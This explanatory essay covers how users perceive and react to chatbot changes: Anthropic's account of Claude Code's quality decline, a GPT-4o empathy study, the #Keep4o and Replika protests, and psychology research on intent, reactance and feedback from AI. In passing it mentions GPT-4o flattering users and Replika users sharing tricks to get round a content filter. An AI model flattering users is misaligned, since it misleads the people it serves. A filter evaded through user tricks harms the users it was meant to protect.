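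Anthropic published its full account on 23 April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the trouble to three changes.

| Change | In force | Purpose, according to Anthropic | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering the default effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | To shorten waits so long that the tool seemed frozen | Users preferred better answers to faster ones |
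| Clearing old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | To make such sessions quicker and cheaper to resume | A bug kept clearing it on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had done things |
| Telling Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls, and usually at most 100 in a final answer | 16 to 20 April | To make Claude less wordy | The quality of its code fell, by 3 percent in one evaluation |

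Anthropic deliberately traded some reasoning for speed when it lowered the effort setting. The forgetfulness was a bug. The word limit was also deliberate, but Anthropic did not expect it to reduce quality, because weeks of internal testing had shown no loss.

Users detected these problems better than the company's own tests did. Anthropic began to investigate in early March, but neither its evaluations nor its employees' everyday use reproduced the problems at first. Many employees were using a different version of the tool, and an unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most sessions. The company said users' reports allowed it to find and fix the faults. Willison (2026) likewise concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". LeadDev noted that the account appeared about seven weeks after the first change.

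Some of the evidence users shared was still wrong. On 12 April, the operators of the BridgeBench test announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3 percent accuracy to 68.3 percent, and called this proof of nerfing. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from thirty. On the six tasks included in both runs, the score had fallen from 87.6 to 85.4 percent, which could easily be chance. A popular post on X claimed that someone had measured a 67 percent drop in how smart Claude was. That figure matches the estimated drop in the length of Claude's reasoning by late February, not a drop in intelligence.

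Anthropic's account probably isn't complete either. Of the three changes, only the effort setting could explain complaints from early March, because the bug and the word limit came later. If a decline began in mid-February, none of the three can explain it. Adaptive thinking was introduced at about that time, and Cherny had linked it to the model inventing facts, but the account does not list it as a cause. Users found other changes too. One person analysed nearly 120,000 requests and concluded that Anthropic had cut the time it stores a conversation for cheap reuse from an hour to five minutes. An Anthropic engineer confirmed that the company had deliberately made a change on 6 March, but disputed that it left users worse off.

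### "We never intentionally degrade our models"

That sentence comes from Anthropic's account, and in a narrow sense the evidence supports it. Opus 4.6 itself did not change, and developers who used it through Anthropic's API, without Claude Code, were unaffected. Willison also attributed the faults to the software around the models.

But Claude Code users care about the answers they get, and Anthropic knowingly accepted slightly worse ones when it lowered the default effort. Its tests had found "slightly lower intelligence" at medium effort, along with much shorter waits for most tasks. The change was reasonable to try, and Anthropic told users about it. Still, users who said "they made it think less on purpose" were right. If people judge companies as they judged the chairman in Knobe's story, many would say that Anthropic made the answers worse intentionally, although it seems to have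 cared about the loss and thought it was small.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic did this to save computing power. Cherny first said the reason was that users had complained about Claude using too many tokens, the small pieces of text that count towards their usage limits. Long waits were more prominent in the later account. Anthropic told Axios that the changes had nothing to do with a shortage of computing power. Less reasoning saves users time and tokens and also saves the company computing power, so nobody can tell from the answers which saving the company intended.

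All three changes in the table were attempts to make Claude write or process less text. A company would do that if it were short of capacity or if its users complained about slow, expensive sessions, and both were true of Anthropic. The company acknowledged that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*).

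The bug does not fit well with the theory of deliberate rationing, because it made Anthropic's computers do more work. Whenever the software dropped Claude's earlier reasoning, it could not reuse the stored copy of the conversation and had to reprocess more of the text. Anthropic believes this is why some people reached their usage limits so quickly.

Some users doubted the account. InfoQ (2026) quotes one who called latency, or waiting time, "a convenient excuse". Users also noted that the account did not mention Claude Code passing some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model. Anthropic's early replies had made people less willing to believe the later explanation. Nolan writes that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and that some users felt "gaslit".

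Less than seven weeks after writing "never", Anthropic released Fable 5 with hidden limits on help with developing frontier models. The company estimated that these would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). It imposed them for safety reasons, not to cut costs, but it did intentionally make some answers worse. A general denial like Anthropic's is therefore weak evidence about any particular change. The dated list of changes is stronger, because users can compare it with their own logs and with the public list of updates.

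### How far terse answers support a motive

Terse answers are stronger evidence of cost-cutting when other explanations predict them less well. Suppose that, before seeing any answers, a user thinks a change in a chatbot's manner has a 20 percent chance of coming from cost-cutting, 30 percent from a bug and 50 percent from a side effect of some other goal. The user also thinks cost-cutting would produce terse answers 80 percent of the time, a bug 40 percent and a side effect 60 percent. These numbers are invented, but they favour the user's suspicion because they make cost-cutting the best predictor of terseness.

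Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities. The user multiplies each cause's starting probability by the chance of terse answers under that cause, then divides each product by the sum of the products, which here is 0.58.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of terse answers | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-cutting | 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 | 27.6% |
| Bug | 30% | 0.4 | 0.12 | 20.7% |
| Side effect | 50% | 0.6 | 0.30 | 51.7% |

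Terse answers raise the probability of cost-cutting only from 20 percent to about 28 percent, and a side effect is still nearly twice as likely as cost-cutting. The calculation assumes only one explanation is true, although Claude Code had several problems at once. Two people can read the same four dry sentences differently because they start with different beliefs. Someone who started out 60 percent sure of cost-cutting, with the rest split evenly between the other two explanations, would end up about 71 percent sure.

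A better test is to look for something that cost-cutting predicts and the other explanations don't. For example, a company short of computing power might give worse answers when its servers are busiest. Suppose the chance of this pattern is 60 percent under cost-cutting and 10 percent under either of the other explanations. Finding it would raise the first user's estimate from 28 percent to 70 percent, while not finding it would lower the estimate to 14 percent.

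benvanik's analysis of the Claude Code logs includes roughly this test. Users had suspected that Claude reasoned least during American business hours. For the period after Anthropic hid the reasoning, the analysis estimated more reasoning during working hours on the US west coast (589 characters) than in the evening and overnight (485). It still concluded that Anthropic was rationing, citing low estimates at 5 and 7 p.m., which it took to be times of heavy internet use.

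Choosing the busy hours after seeing the results makes it easy to find support for a theory. Anthropic had publicly given its peak hours as 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. Between 7 and 11, the hourly estimates ranged from 441 to 647 characters, which was typical of the whole day. This doesn't rule out cost-cutting, since a company can save money at every hour, but it weakens the case for rationing by load.

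### Whether newer models lost their empathy

Users can also be right that a chatbot has changed but wrong about what changed. Many people who missed GPT-4o said its successors had lost its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by comparing GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Each model went through every conversation five times, giving ten answers each time, for 2,100 answers in total. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 10 on six scales.

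| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant. The later models were better at recognising a crisis and worse at avoiding advice that should come from a professional, and both differences were significant. Some of the largest gaps don't show up in the averages. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third answers, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

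If these results are right, people may have thought a model cared less when it was in fact quicker to detect danger. Keeman and Keeman suggest the impression may also have come from GPT-4o's more variable quality. It may have produced occasional moments of unusual understanding that people remembered, while GPT-5-mini was consistently good. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's, and there was no comparable campaign to save it. The researchers reply that few people used o4-mini for conversation. That may be true, but the study had no human participants, so it can't show what people noticed or remembered.

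The finding about empathy is also less secure than the title suggests. Keido Labs, which the first author founded, makes the scoring software, and nobody had yet checked its scores against those of human experts. Style, such as apologetic phrasing, can sway a model acting as judge. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which left little room for one to look better than another. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't rule out a real one, particularly with only 70 conversations per model.

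The choice of models matters even more. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, a small model, through OpenAI's programming interface, whereas many users who complained were comparing GPT-4o with full-size successors in ChatGPT. The interface leaves out ChatGPT's system prompt, memory and router. The researchers' prompt also told every model to "Be warm", which could have hidden the coldness that users were complaining about. The empathy scale measured whether an answer recognised and validated feelings. An answer could do that well and still lack the playfulness, length or familiar phrasing that people missed.

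OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after the complaints, so it evidently thought there was something to correct. A stronger test would give people who miss GPT-4o unlabelled answers from that model and from the full GPT-5, both with ChatGPT's own settings, and ask which they find warmer. If they could not tell the two apart, that would greatly strengthen the case that they had imagined the coldness.

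## Grief, anger and protest after a change

People can grieve for a chatbot's old manner, or be furious about losing it, even if they are wrong about why it changed. What they believe about the cause may still affect how bad the loss feels. The Claude user with the four dry sentences has lost the same thing whether the cause was a bug or a plan to save money, but the plan would probably upset them more. Psychologists have tested this idea with electric shocks and imaginary pay cuts.

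### Intended harm

Gray and Wegner (2008), in *The Sting of Intentional Pain*, studied 43 people, each with a partner in another room. The partner, who was secretly working with the researchers, repeatedly chose whether the participant would next rate an electric shock or compare musical tones. For one group, the partner chose the shock. For the other, the partner chose the tones, but participants knew that the computer was delivering the opposite of each choice and that the partner was unaware of this. Both groups saw on a screen which task was coming, so the shocks surprised neither group.

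The researchers had set the voltage for each person in advance. On a seven-point scale of discomfort, people rated the shocks at 3.62 on average when their partner meant to give them and 3.00 when the partner did not. Ratings of the unintended shocks fell as the experiment went on, while ratings of the intended ones did not. If people react to chatbots in the same way, users who think a change was accidental should gradually stop minding the new manner, while users who think it was deliberate should keep minding it. Studies of forums can't easily show this because they mostly track posts rather than individual users.

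The other person's motive also matters. In *The Power of Good Intentions* (2012), Gray added a group who learned that their partner believed each shock would earn the participant a ticket in a $50 lottery. Pain ratings, adjusted for how people had rated practice shocks, averaged 4.48 for malicious shocks, 4.23 for accidental ones and 3.95 for well-meant ones. The differences are small, but well-meant shocks hurt less than accidental ones. By analogy, someone who believes that OpenAI diverted a message to protect them should mind less than someone who blames a bug. The analogy is limited, though, because most people would like a lottery ticket, while many ChatGPT users did not want the protection or did not believe in it.

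In experiments by Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske, people read about the chief executive of a profit-sharing company whose bad investment cost the employees part of their pay. According to The Huffington Post, people thought the pay cut was worse if they had read that the executive caused it on purpose than if they had read that it was a mistake, although the employees lost the same amount. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), Ames and Fiske report that the bias persisted when people had an incentive to be accurate, and they attribute it to the wish to blame someone. Users who think a company shortened its chatbot's answers deliberately may therefore overestimate how much shorter the answers have become.

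Users often have no explanation for a change. An experiment on a different subject, in *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, suggests that they won't necessarily assume the worst. People rated the harm of an alleged act of cultural appropriation at 4.49 on average when they knew of a bad intention, 2.32 when they knew of a good one and 2.99 when they knew of neither. Users who already distrust a company would probably be less generous.

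Showing that a change was an accident may not end the anger. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* (2026), a review of research on political hostility, notes that people also blame others for harm that those others should have foreseen but didn't. Even if OpenAI truthfully said it hadn't meant to make GPT-4o flatter people, users could still be angry that it had no test for flattery.

### Lost freedom

Some anger may have little to do with intentions. In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who lose a freedom, or fear losing it, feel an urge to get it back, which he called *reactance*. They may argue, insult whoever restricted them or want the forbidden thing more. In a 1970 experiment described in *Reactance Theory*, people were more likely to adopt an opinion after a speaker told them they could not. Brehm expected reactance to be stronger when nothing else would meet the same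 need. Researchers have hardly tested this prediction, but it would apply to people who thought no other model could replace GPT-4o.

Even a restriction with a reason behind it can provoke reactance. Sittenthaler, Steindl and Jonas (2015), in *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, asked 57 students in Salzburg to imagine phoning a landlord about a flat. In one version, the landlord refuses to rent to a student and hangs up. In another, the landlord apologises and explains that earlier student tenants caused trouble. In a third, the student gets the flat.

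The students then rated how restricted and pressured they felt, from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.84 after the bare refusal, 3.78 after the explained one and 2.19 when they got the flat. Anger averaged 3.35, 3.19 and 2.00, in the same order. The explanation seemed only to delay the reaction, since heart rates rose at once after the bare refusal but mostly later after the explained one.

The experiment had about 19 students in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from explaining. The landlord's excuse was also rather poor, since it penalised the caller for other people's behaviour. Still, a company with a defensible reason for removing a model should expect some anger just because people can no longer choose it.

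It is less clear whether reactance grows when people see intent behind the restriction. A Duke University dissertation, *Reactance as a result of repeated threats and an intervening restoration*, tested the idea that a second threat reveals the intent behind the first. If it does, two threats from the same source should have produced the most resistance, but resistance increased only when the threats came from different sources.

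### The removal and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to Wu, who also notes that OpenAI had it write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, but many people complained that they had no warning of losing the old model. One Reddit user, quoted by SBS, wrote "I literally lost my only friend overnight" after ChatGPT replied that morning with a single sentence instead of "a little paragraph with an exclamation point".

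Within hours of OpenAI removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, thousands of people were posting petitions and testimonials, many with the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days, Altman acknowledged the complaints and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as a selectable older model. Some users didn't get it back immediately, including one who wrote that they were "stuck on a teams account" without it. OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their work to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It kept the model in ChatGPT until February 2026.

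*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read all of them. About 13 percent of the posts described relying on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, about 27 percent described an attachment to it, and about 6 percent described both. Someone who used the model in a creative business called its removal "a huge blow". Another person had named their companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others were angry about the decision itself. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

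Lai then tested whether people who wrote about losing a choice protested differently. Software searched each post for words about lost choice and for two kinds of protest. *Rights-based* protest used words about consent, fair treatment or a say in decisions, while *relational* protest used words about friends, souls and betrayal. Of the posts that mentioned lost choice, 27.7 percent also contained rights-based protest, compared with 14.9 percent of the others. Relational protest was only slightly more common in posts about lost choice, and the difference could be due to chance.

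The wording of the complaint made a large difference.

| How the post described lost choice | Posts | Rights-based protest | Relational protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only by implication | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Openly, without coercive wording | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| With coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Lai sees a pattern like reactance here, in which people who feel forced demand their rights instead of only mourning. That is plausible, but the 51.6 percent represents only 16 of 31 posts. All 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, so a few prolific writers could have produced much of the pattern. People who write "forced" may also be people who would write about rights anyway.

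Coercive words describe more than a missing option. People who say that OpenAI "forced" GPT-5 on them are saying that it overrode them, and come close to saying that it meant to. The 41 posts that complained of lost choice without such words contained no more rights-based protest than the rest. The jump in the last row may therefore reflect the intent people ascribed to OpenAI as much as their loss of choice.

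### Reasons and demands

The campaign continued after GPT-4o returned. Wu followed it until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing a change to it. A post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
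| The way GPT-4o talked and the quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and a shared history of working together | 11.4% |

Of the posts that gave rights as a reason, 34 percent gave no other reason, compared with 11 percent of the posts about GPT-4o's way of talking. Half of the posts that demanded more control over models mentioned rights, but only 11 percent mentioned trust or a relationship. These results fit Lai's finding that anger about choice is partly separate from grief, although both studies drew on the same campaign.

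Even in a campaign named after keeping GPT-4o, users demanded accountability from OpenAI slightly more often than access to the model. In 46 percent of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself, answer complaints or take responsibility. In 42 percent they wanted access to the model, and in about 1 percent they wanted compensation or another remedy. The protesters had apparently come to care about how OpenAI treated them as well as about losing the model.

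These percentages are provisional. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts, and one person who had not helped to write the categories checked the reasons in a sample of 200. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, that person's agreement with the majority of five AI models was 0.62 for trust and relationships and 0.59 for rights. Nobody had yet checked the demands in this way.

### Grief on Reddit, and who posts there

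The best-known earlier case involved Replika, an AI companion app. In February 2023, after an Italian regulator raised concerns about children, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play for all users without warning. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered, "let's change the subject". In March, the company let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which Julian De Freitas and his colleagues compared reactions to this update and to GPT-5. They analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent for Replika and from 20 to 33 percent for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT rise is similar to the one Rahimzadeh and colleagues found around the same release.

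Sadness and anger about the loss also increased, and users of both Replika and ChatGPT wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20 percent on the Replika forums and 15 percent on the ChatGPT forums used terms such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope". Such terms are a reason for concern but aren't enough to diagnose the people who wrote them.

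The rise was larger for Replika, which gave no notice of its change, than for OpenAI, which had at least advertised GPT-5. The lack of notice may have made the change hurt more, but the comparison can't separate its effect from other differences between the two cases. Replika sells companionship, roughly half of its users were in romantic relationships with their companions, and the update seemed to many of them like a rejection.

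The size of the rise also depends on the method. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, had already analysed 12,793 posts about the Replika update. Their daily averages imply that the share of negative posts rose from about 25 to 38 percent, roughly half the increase in the later study. They ruled out some other explanations, because negative posts did not rise similarly in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023.

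In their data, posting on the Replika forums rose from 93 posts a day to 374 after the unpopular update. Negative posts rose about sixfold, from 23 a day to 141, but positive posts also more than doubled, from 24 to 60. Many of the positive posts were jokes, tricks for getting round the filter and fond memories. The extra posts may have come from regular members who had changed their minds, or from people who only post when they are upset. Following the same accounts before and after the update would help to show which, but would still miss everyone who never posts.

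A protest hashtag is an even more selective source. People who liked GPT-5 or did not notice the change had no reason to write #Keep4o, so neither Lai nor Wu can say how common grief was among ChatGPT's users. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's data wrote nearly ten posts each on average. People may also exaggerate for their audience, but those who grieved privately or quietly left do not appear in the data.

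In *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction*, Shang and Liu (2025) found a milder reaction in four general AI forums on Reddit. Across 22,411 comments, average sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1 fell only from 0.479 to 0.435 after GPT-5 came out, and complaints about performance rose from 11 to 13 percent. Only 1.2 percent of the comments used words of betrayal, which is about the closest the study comes to measuring whether users ascribed intent.

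Shang and Liu also compared the tone of 133 earlier comments about what people expected with that of 3,412 later comments about what they got. The later comments scored 0.269 points lower. People may well have been disappointed, but the comparison does not follow the same people over time. AI models did almost all of the research and writing, and the results contain errors. The paper gives the number of user types as both ten and eleven, and lists an average answer length of 8 for GPT-5 against 1,018 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 figure looks like a technical failure, since even curt answers are longer than that. These figures deserve much less weight than the others.

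### Telling the losses apart

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, users could lose a working tool, a companion and a choice of model, and they could also believe that the company had not cared. If someone had several of these reasons to be upset, a post they wrote that week can't show how much each contributed, but experiments that change one factor at a time can.

No study here has isolated the effect of ascribed intent on how users react to a change in a chatbot. Researchers could do so by borrowing the swap Gray and Wegner used. Everyone would get the same cold chatbot, but some would be told that the company had chosen it, and others that the company had chosen a warm one but a fault had delivered the cold one. If the first group were angrier, only their belief about the company's intent could explain the difference. Until someone runs such a study, the claim that seeing intent makes a chatbot's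 change hurt more rests on analogies with shocks, pay cuts and the like.

People can apparently be disappointed to lose a useful product without grieving for it as they would for a lost relationship. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing their companion and several other things, including their favourite app. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing the app (75.4 out of 100) as by losing Replika (74.9), but they expected to mourn Replika more than anything else on the list except a pet.

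In two further experiments, users of AI companions recruited through a survey site were asked to imagine an update to their own companion. This avoids relying on people who post in forums, but imagining a loss is different from experiencing one.

| Imagined result of the update | Expected mourning, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **First experiment, 320 people** | |
| No change | 8.5 |
| No change, with the option to go back | 16.2 |
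| Companion turns cold | 50.6 |
| Companion turns cold, with the option to go back | 39.0 |
| **Second experiment, 302 people** | |
| No change | 13.9 |
| Companion understands language and feelings better | 21.4 |
| Companion can talk to thousands more users and fall in love with hundreds | 40.0 |

In the second experiment, most people agreed that both new versions were technically more capable, so lost function can't explain the mourning. They mourned most when the improvement made the relationship less special. People who rated the companion as less like the same individual also tended to mourn more. Even an improvement in its understanding made it seem less like the original, which may be why this change caused a little mourning too.

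The first experiment shows that coldness alone can make people expect to grieve. It is unclear whom they would blame, because they read both that the company had updated the app and that the companion had "lost interest", so they could have seen intent in the company or the companion.

The option to go back reduced mourning for the cold companion by about 12 points. The option gave people both a choice and a way to have the old companion again, so either could explain the reduction. OpenAI also combined the two when it brought back GPT-4o. An experiment could separate them by restoring the old companion for everyone, letting half of the participants make that decision and making it for the other half.

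When nothing had changed, the option had the opposite effect and nearly doubled mourning. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the option made people wonder whether the update had altered their companion in some hidden way.

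## Why people reject criticism when they doubt the critic's motives

Suppose the user who suspects Anthropic of saving money asks Claude to look over a job application letter. Claude answers, in four sentences, that the letter lists duties but not achievements. This is *candid feedback*, meaning honest and relevant criticism that the user would rather not hear. The user could rewrite the letter or decide that a cheaper Claude no longer reads things properly. Psychologists have studied this kind of choice for decades, mostly among employees and students criticized by other people, and more recently among people criticized by machines.

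### From hearing criticism to acting on it

*Consequences of individual feedback on behavior in organizations* (Ilgen, Fisher and Taylor, 1979) reviewed the research on feedback at work and divided people's responses into steps. Someone has to notice the feedback, accept it, want to respond to it and then respond. Acceptance here means only believing that the feedback describes one's performance accurately. An applicant can accept that the letter is weak and still send it because the deadline is tonight.

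In this model, people accept feedback more readily from a source they consider expert. The critic's motives matter too, because some critics would object even to good work. Suppose half of all application letters are weak, and a fair critic objects to 80 percent of the weak ones and 20 percent of the good ones. An objection from this critic raises the chance that a letter is weak from 50 to 80 percent. If another critic likes finding fault and objects to 80 percent of letters whatever their quality, an objection from that critic leaves the chance at 50 percent.

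These invented figures illustrate why it can be sensible to ignore a biased critic's verdict, but ignoring the critic's reasons is less sensible. If the critic points out that the letter names the wrong company, the applicant can check whether that is true, whatever the critic's motive.

Motives could also matter after someone accepts criticism, if they don't act on it because they don't want to please the critic. But a change in how credible people find feedback doesn't always change how they plan to respond. *The effect of others' attributions in feedback* describes a 1986 experiment by Bannister, in which people received feedback, explained their own performance and then read a supervisor's explanation of it. When the two explanations differed, people's satisfaction and their view of the feedback's credibility changed, but what they intended to do about it did not.

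Employees can imagine many reasons for a supervisor's comments. In *Measuring Subordinate Perceptions of Supervisor Feedback Intentions*, Fedor, Buckley and Eder (1990) asked 49 people to list the intentions a supervisor might have. They also asked 220 people to rate how effective feedback would be if a supervisor gave it with intentions like these. The ratings measure what people expect to work, not how they react when a supervisor criticises them.

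According to research summarised in *A Human-Machine Comparative Study on Employee Motivation for Performance Improvement* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2024), employees who see malice in criticism tend to blame something outside themselves, while those who think the manager wants to help are more likely to look for the cause in their own work. But even a well-meaning critic starts at a disadvantage, because people generally accept criticism less readily than praise and think it less accurate, as *When is criticism not constructive?* notes.

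### Criticism from someone who may be prejudiced

Prejudice gives people an especially good reason to doubt a critic. Jennifer Crocker and colleagues found in 1991 that women who received negative feedback from a sexist evaluator felt less depressed than women who received it from one who was not. Blaming the evaluator's prejudice apparently made the feedback less upsetting, but it may also have led some of the women to dismiss useful comments.

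People can discount praise for similar reasons. In a 1984 experiment by Brenda Major and colleagues, a man who was single and looking for a partner praised essays by physically attractive women. The women discounted the praise more if he could see them than if he couldn't.

Critics who want to be believed might try to show that they don't have a bad motive. Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) tested this in *The mentor's dilemma* with Black and White undergraduates, who received detailed and mostly negative comments from a White reviewer on their essays. One group got only the criticism, a second also got general praise, and a third also learned that the reviewer was applying high standards and believed they could meet them. The third version, later called *wise feedback*, made Black students less likely to suspect bias and more motivated to revise, while White students reacted much the same to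 all three.

The praise did not help Black students. Too much praise can even confirm a suspicion, because it may imply that the reviewer expected little. In follow-up experiments, neither mentioning high standards nor giving the reassurance was enough on its own.

### The note on the essay

Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2013), in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*, tested the idea in classrooms. In their first study, 44 seventh-grade pupils, half of them Black and half White, wrote an essay about a personal hero. Their teachers, who were all White, marked the drafts as usual. The researchers then attached a note in the teacher's handwriting to each essay. In one version, the reason given for the comments was "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them". In the other, it was "so that you'll have feedback on your paper". The researchers assigned the notes at random,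 and the teachers did not know which pupils got which note.

The pupils had about a week to hand in an optional revision. Among Black pupils, 64 percent of those who got the encouraging note revised, compared with 27 percent of those who got the neutral one. After adjusting for sex, teacher and first-draft score, the figures were 71 and 17 percent. White pupils also revised more often with the encouraging note, 82 percent compared with 64, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

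There were about 11 Black pupils in each group, so the unadjusted difference between the groups comes to roughly four children. The study also doesn't show that the note helped Black pupils more than White pupils, because a direct test of that found no significant difference.

The second study, a year later, had the same teachers and 44 new pupils. This time the teachers required a revision, so the researchers could compare quality. Black pupils who got the encouraging note averaged 11.9 out of 15 on the revised essay, compared with 9.5 for those who got the neutral note. Independent markers who knew nothing about the notes also scored the encouraged group's essays higher. Pupils of both races made more of their teacher's suggested corrections if they got the encouraging note, averaging 5.5 corrections compared with 2.2 for the neutral note.

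Earlier surveys had asked the pupils whether they thought the school treated them fairly. Among Black pupils who received the neutral note, trust in the school correlated strongly with the quality of the revision (0.79). Among those who received the encouraging note, the correlation was 0.06. Trust had also been unrelated to the quality of their first drafts, so the mistrustful pupils were not simply worse or lazier writers. Their mistrust seems to have made a difference only once they had criticism to interpret. However, each of the correlations for revisions is based on fewer than a dozen pupils.

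According to the University of Texas at Austin, a follow-up found that Black pupils had fewer discipline incidents the next year and that more of them were in college more than five years later. SRCD, a child-development research society, describes that work as a pilot experiment with 88 pupils. Such large effects from one sentence would be remarkable, and a larger study would have to confirm them.

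A company could easily add such a sentence to every critical answer its chatbot gives, but it might not work, because the pupils thought the note came from a teacher who knew them. The researchers also left out pupils with the lowest grades, who might have found the note insincere, and those with the highest, who might have found it odd. A chatbot that expressed the same faith in every user would soon seem insincere or odd to some of them.

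### Bad news from a machine

People may doubt an AI's motives less than a person's, since it seems to have no prejudice or sales commission to influence it. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2022) compared how people respond to product and service offers from AI and human agents. When an offer was worse than expected, people were more satisfied and more likely to buy if it came from an AI agent. When it was better than expected, they responded more positively to a human agent. They apparently saw less selfishness in the AI's bad offers and less kindness in its good ones.

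They were partly mistaken, because a company earns the same from a high price whether an AI or a person quotes it. In a University of Kentucky article, *AI bot vs live agent*, Garvey describes looking for a "blind spot" that leads people to accept offers from an AI that they would refuse from a human. Someone with that blind spot judges the agent's motives and overlooks those of the company that set the price.

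The result may not extend to criticism, because an offer doesn't judge someone's work. Wang and colleagues tested criticism in four experiments in China. In the first, 128 people imagined being call-centre sales representatives and read that their performance was below average. Those told by an AI system wanted to improve more than those told by a manager, with averages of 5.49 and 4.94 out of 7.

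In the other three experiments, some participants worked on objective problems, such as forecasting sales, and others on subjective ones, such as settling a conflict at work. Everyone then learned that they had done worse than about 80 percent of the other participants. In the last experiment, researchers posing as the manager or the AI also gave each person comments on their actual answers.

| Wish to improve, out of 7 | Objective task: manager | Objective task: AI | Subjective task: manager | Subjective task: AI |
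|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, 160 people | 4.60 | 5.71 | 6.13 | 5.63 |
| Third experiment, 150 people | 4.35 | 5.60 | 4.92 | 4.57 |
| Fourth experiment, 160 people | 5.09 | 6.19 | 6.43 | 5.95 |

The AI's criticism motivated people more on objective tasks, and the manager's motivated them more on subjective ones, although the subjective difference in the third experiment could be due to chance. In that experiment, people who had a stronger desire to improve also tended to attribute the bad result to their own effort or ability. Wang and colleagues think this is because people see fewer intentions in an AI and so look for the cause in themselves.

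That may be right, but the experiments give it only indirect support. They measured what people thought caused the feedback, not what they thought the critic wanted. People rated the AI as fairer, on questions that included whether the feedback was biased, but those ratings did not explain the difference in motivation. And an AI has no more reason to be spiteful about how someone handled a conflict than about their sales forecast. People may simply think machines are good with numbers and managers are good with people, which would fit the importance Ilgen and colleagues gave to expertise.

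A job application is closer to the subjective tasks. If these results carry over, the applicant would have been more willing to rewrite the letter for a human critic, even if they had not been suspicious of Anthropic.

### Experiments that disagree

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that criticism from an AI can be more discouraging than criticism from a person. Their paper, *The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback*, describes three experiments with 772 employees in China and the United States. In the American experiment, 207 people imagined receiving a report that ranked them in the bottom 30 percent of their department. A report from an AI caused less shame than one from a supervisor (an average of 3.05 versus 3.47 out of 5), but it left people less confident in their own ability (2.63 versus 3.45).

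Both shame and low confidence made people more inclined to withdraw from work, for example by thinking about staying at home. The two effects were about the same size, so the AI's advantage in causing less shame roughly cancelled its disadvantage in lowering confidence more.

In the third experiment, the researchers gave people a test about AI and told some of them, falsely, that they had beaten 90 percent of the others. These people lost more confidence when an AI criticised them than when a manager did. People who thought they knew little about AI lost about the same amount either way. Those who thought they had done well may have taken the AI's criticism more seriously. If so, they lost confidence because they accepted the criticism, and a critic without apparent motives may be harder to dismiss but also more disheartening.

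*Acceptance and motivational effect of AI-driven feedback in the workplace* (2024) reports two German experiments in which people imagined praise or criticism from a human supervisor or an AI. In the first, with 263 people, the AI had a slight advantage when the feedback was negative. When the second repeated the procedure with 449 people, nearly all of them employed, they accepted the human's feedback more readily whether it was positive or negative.

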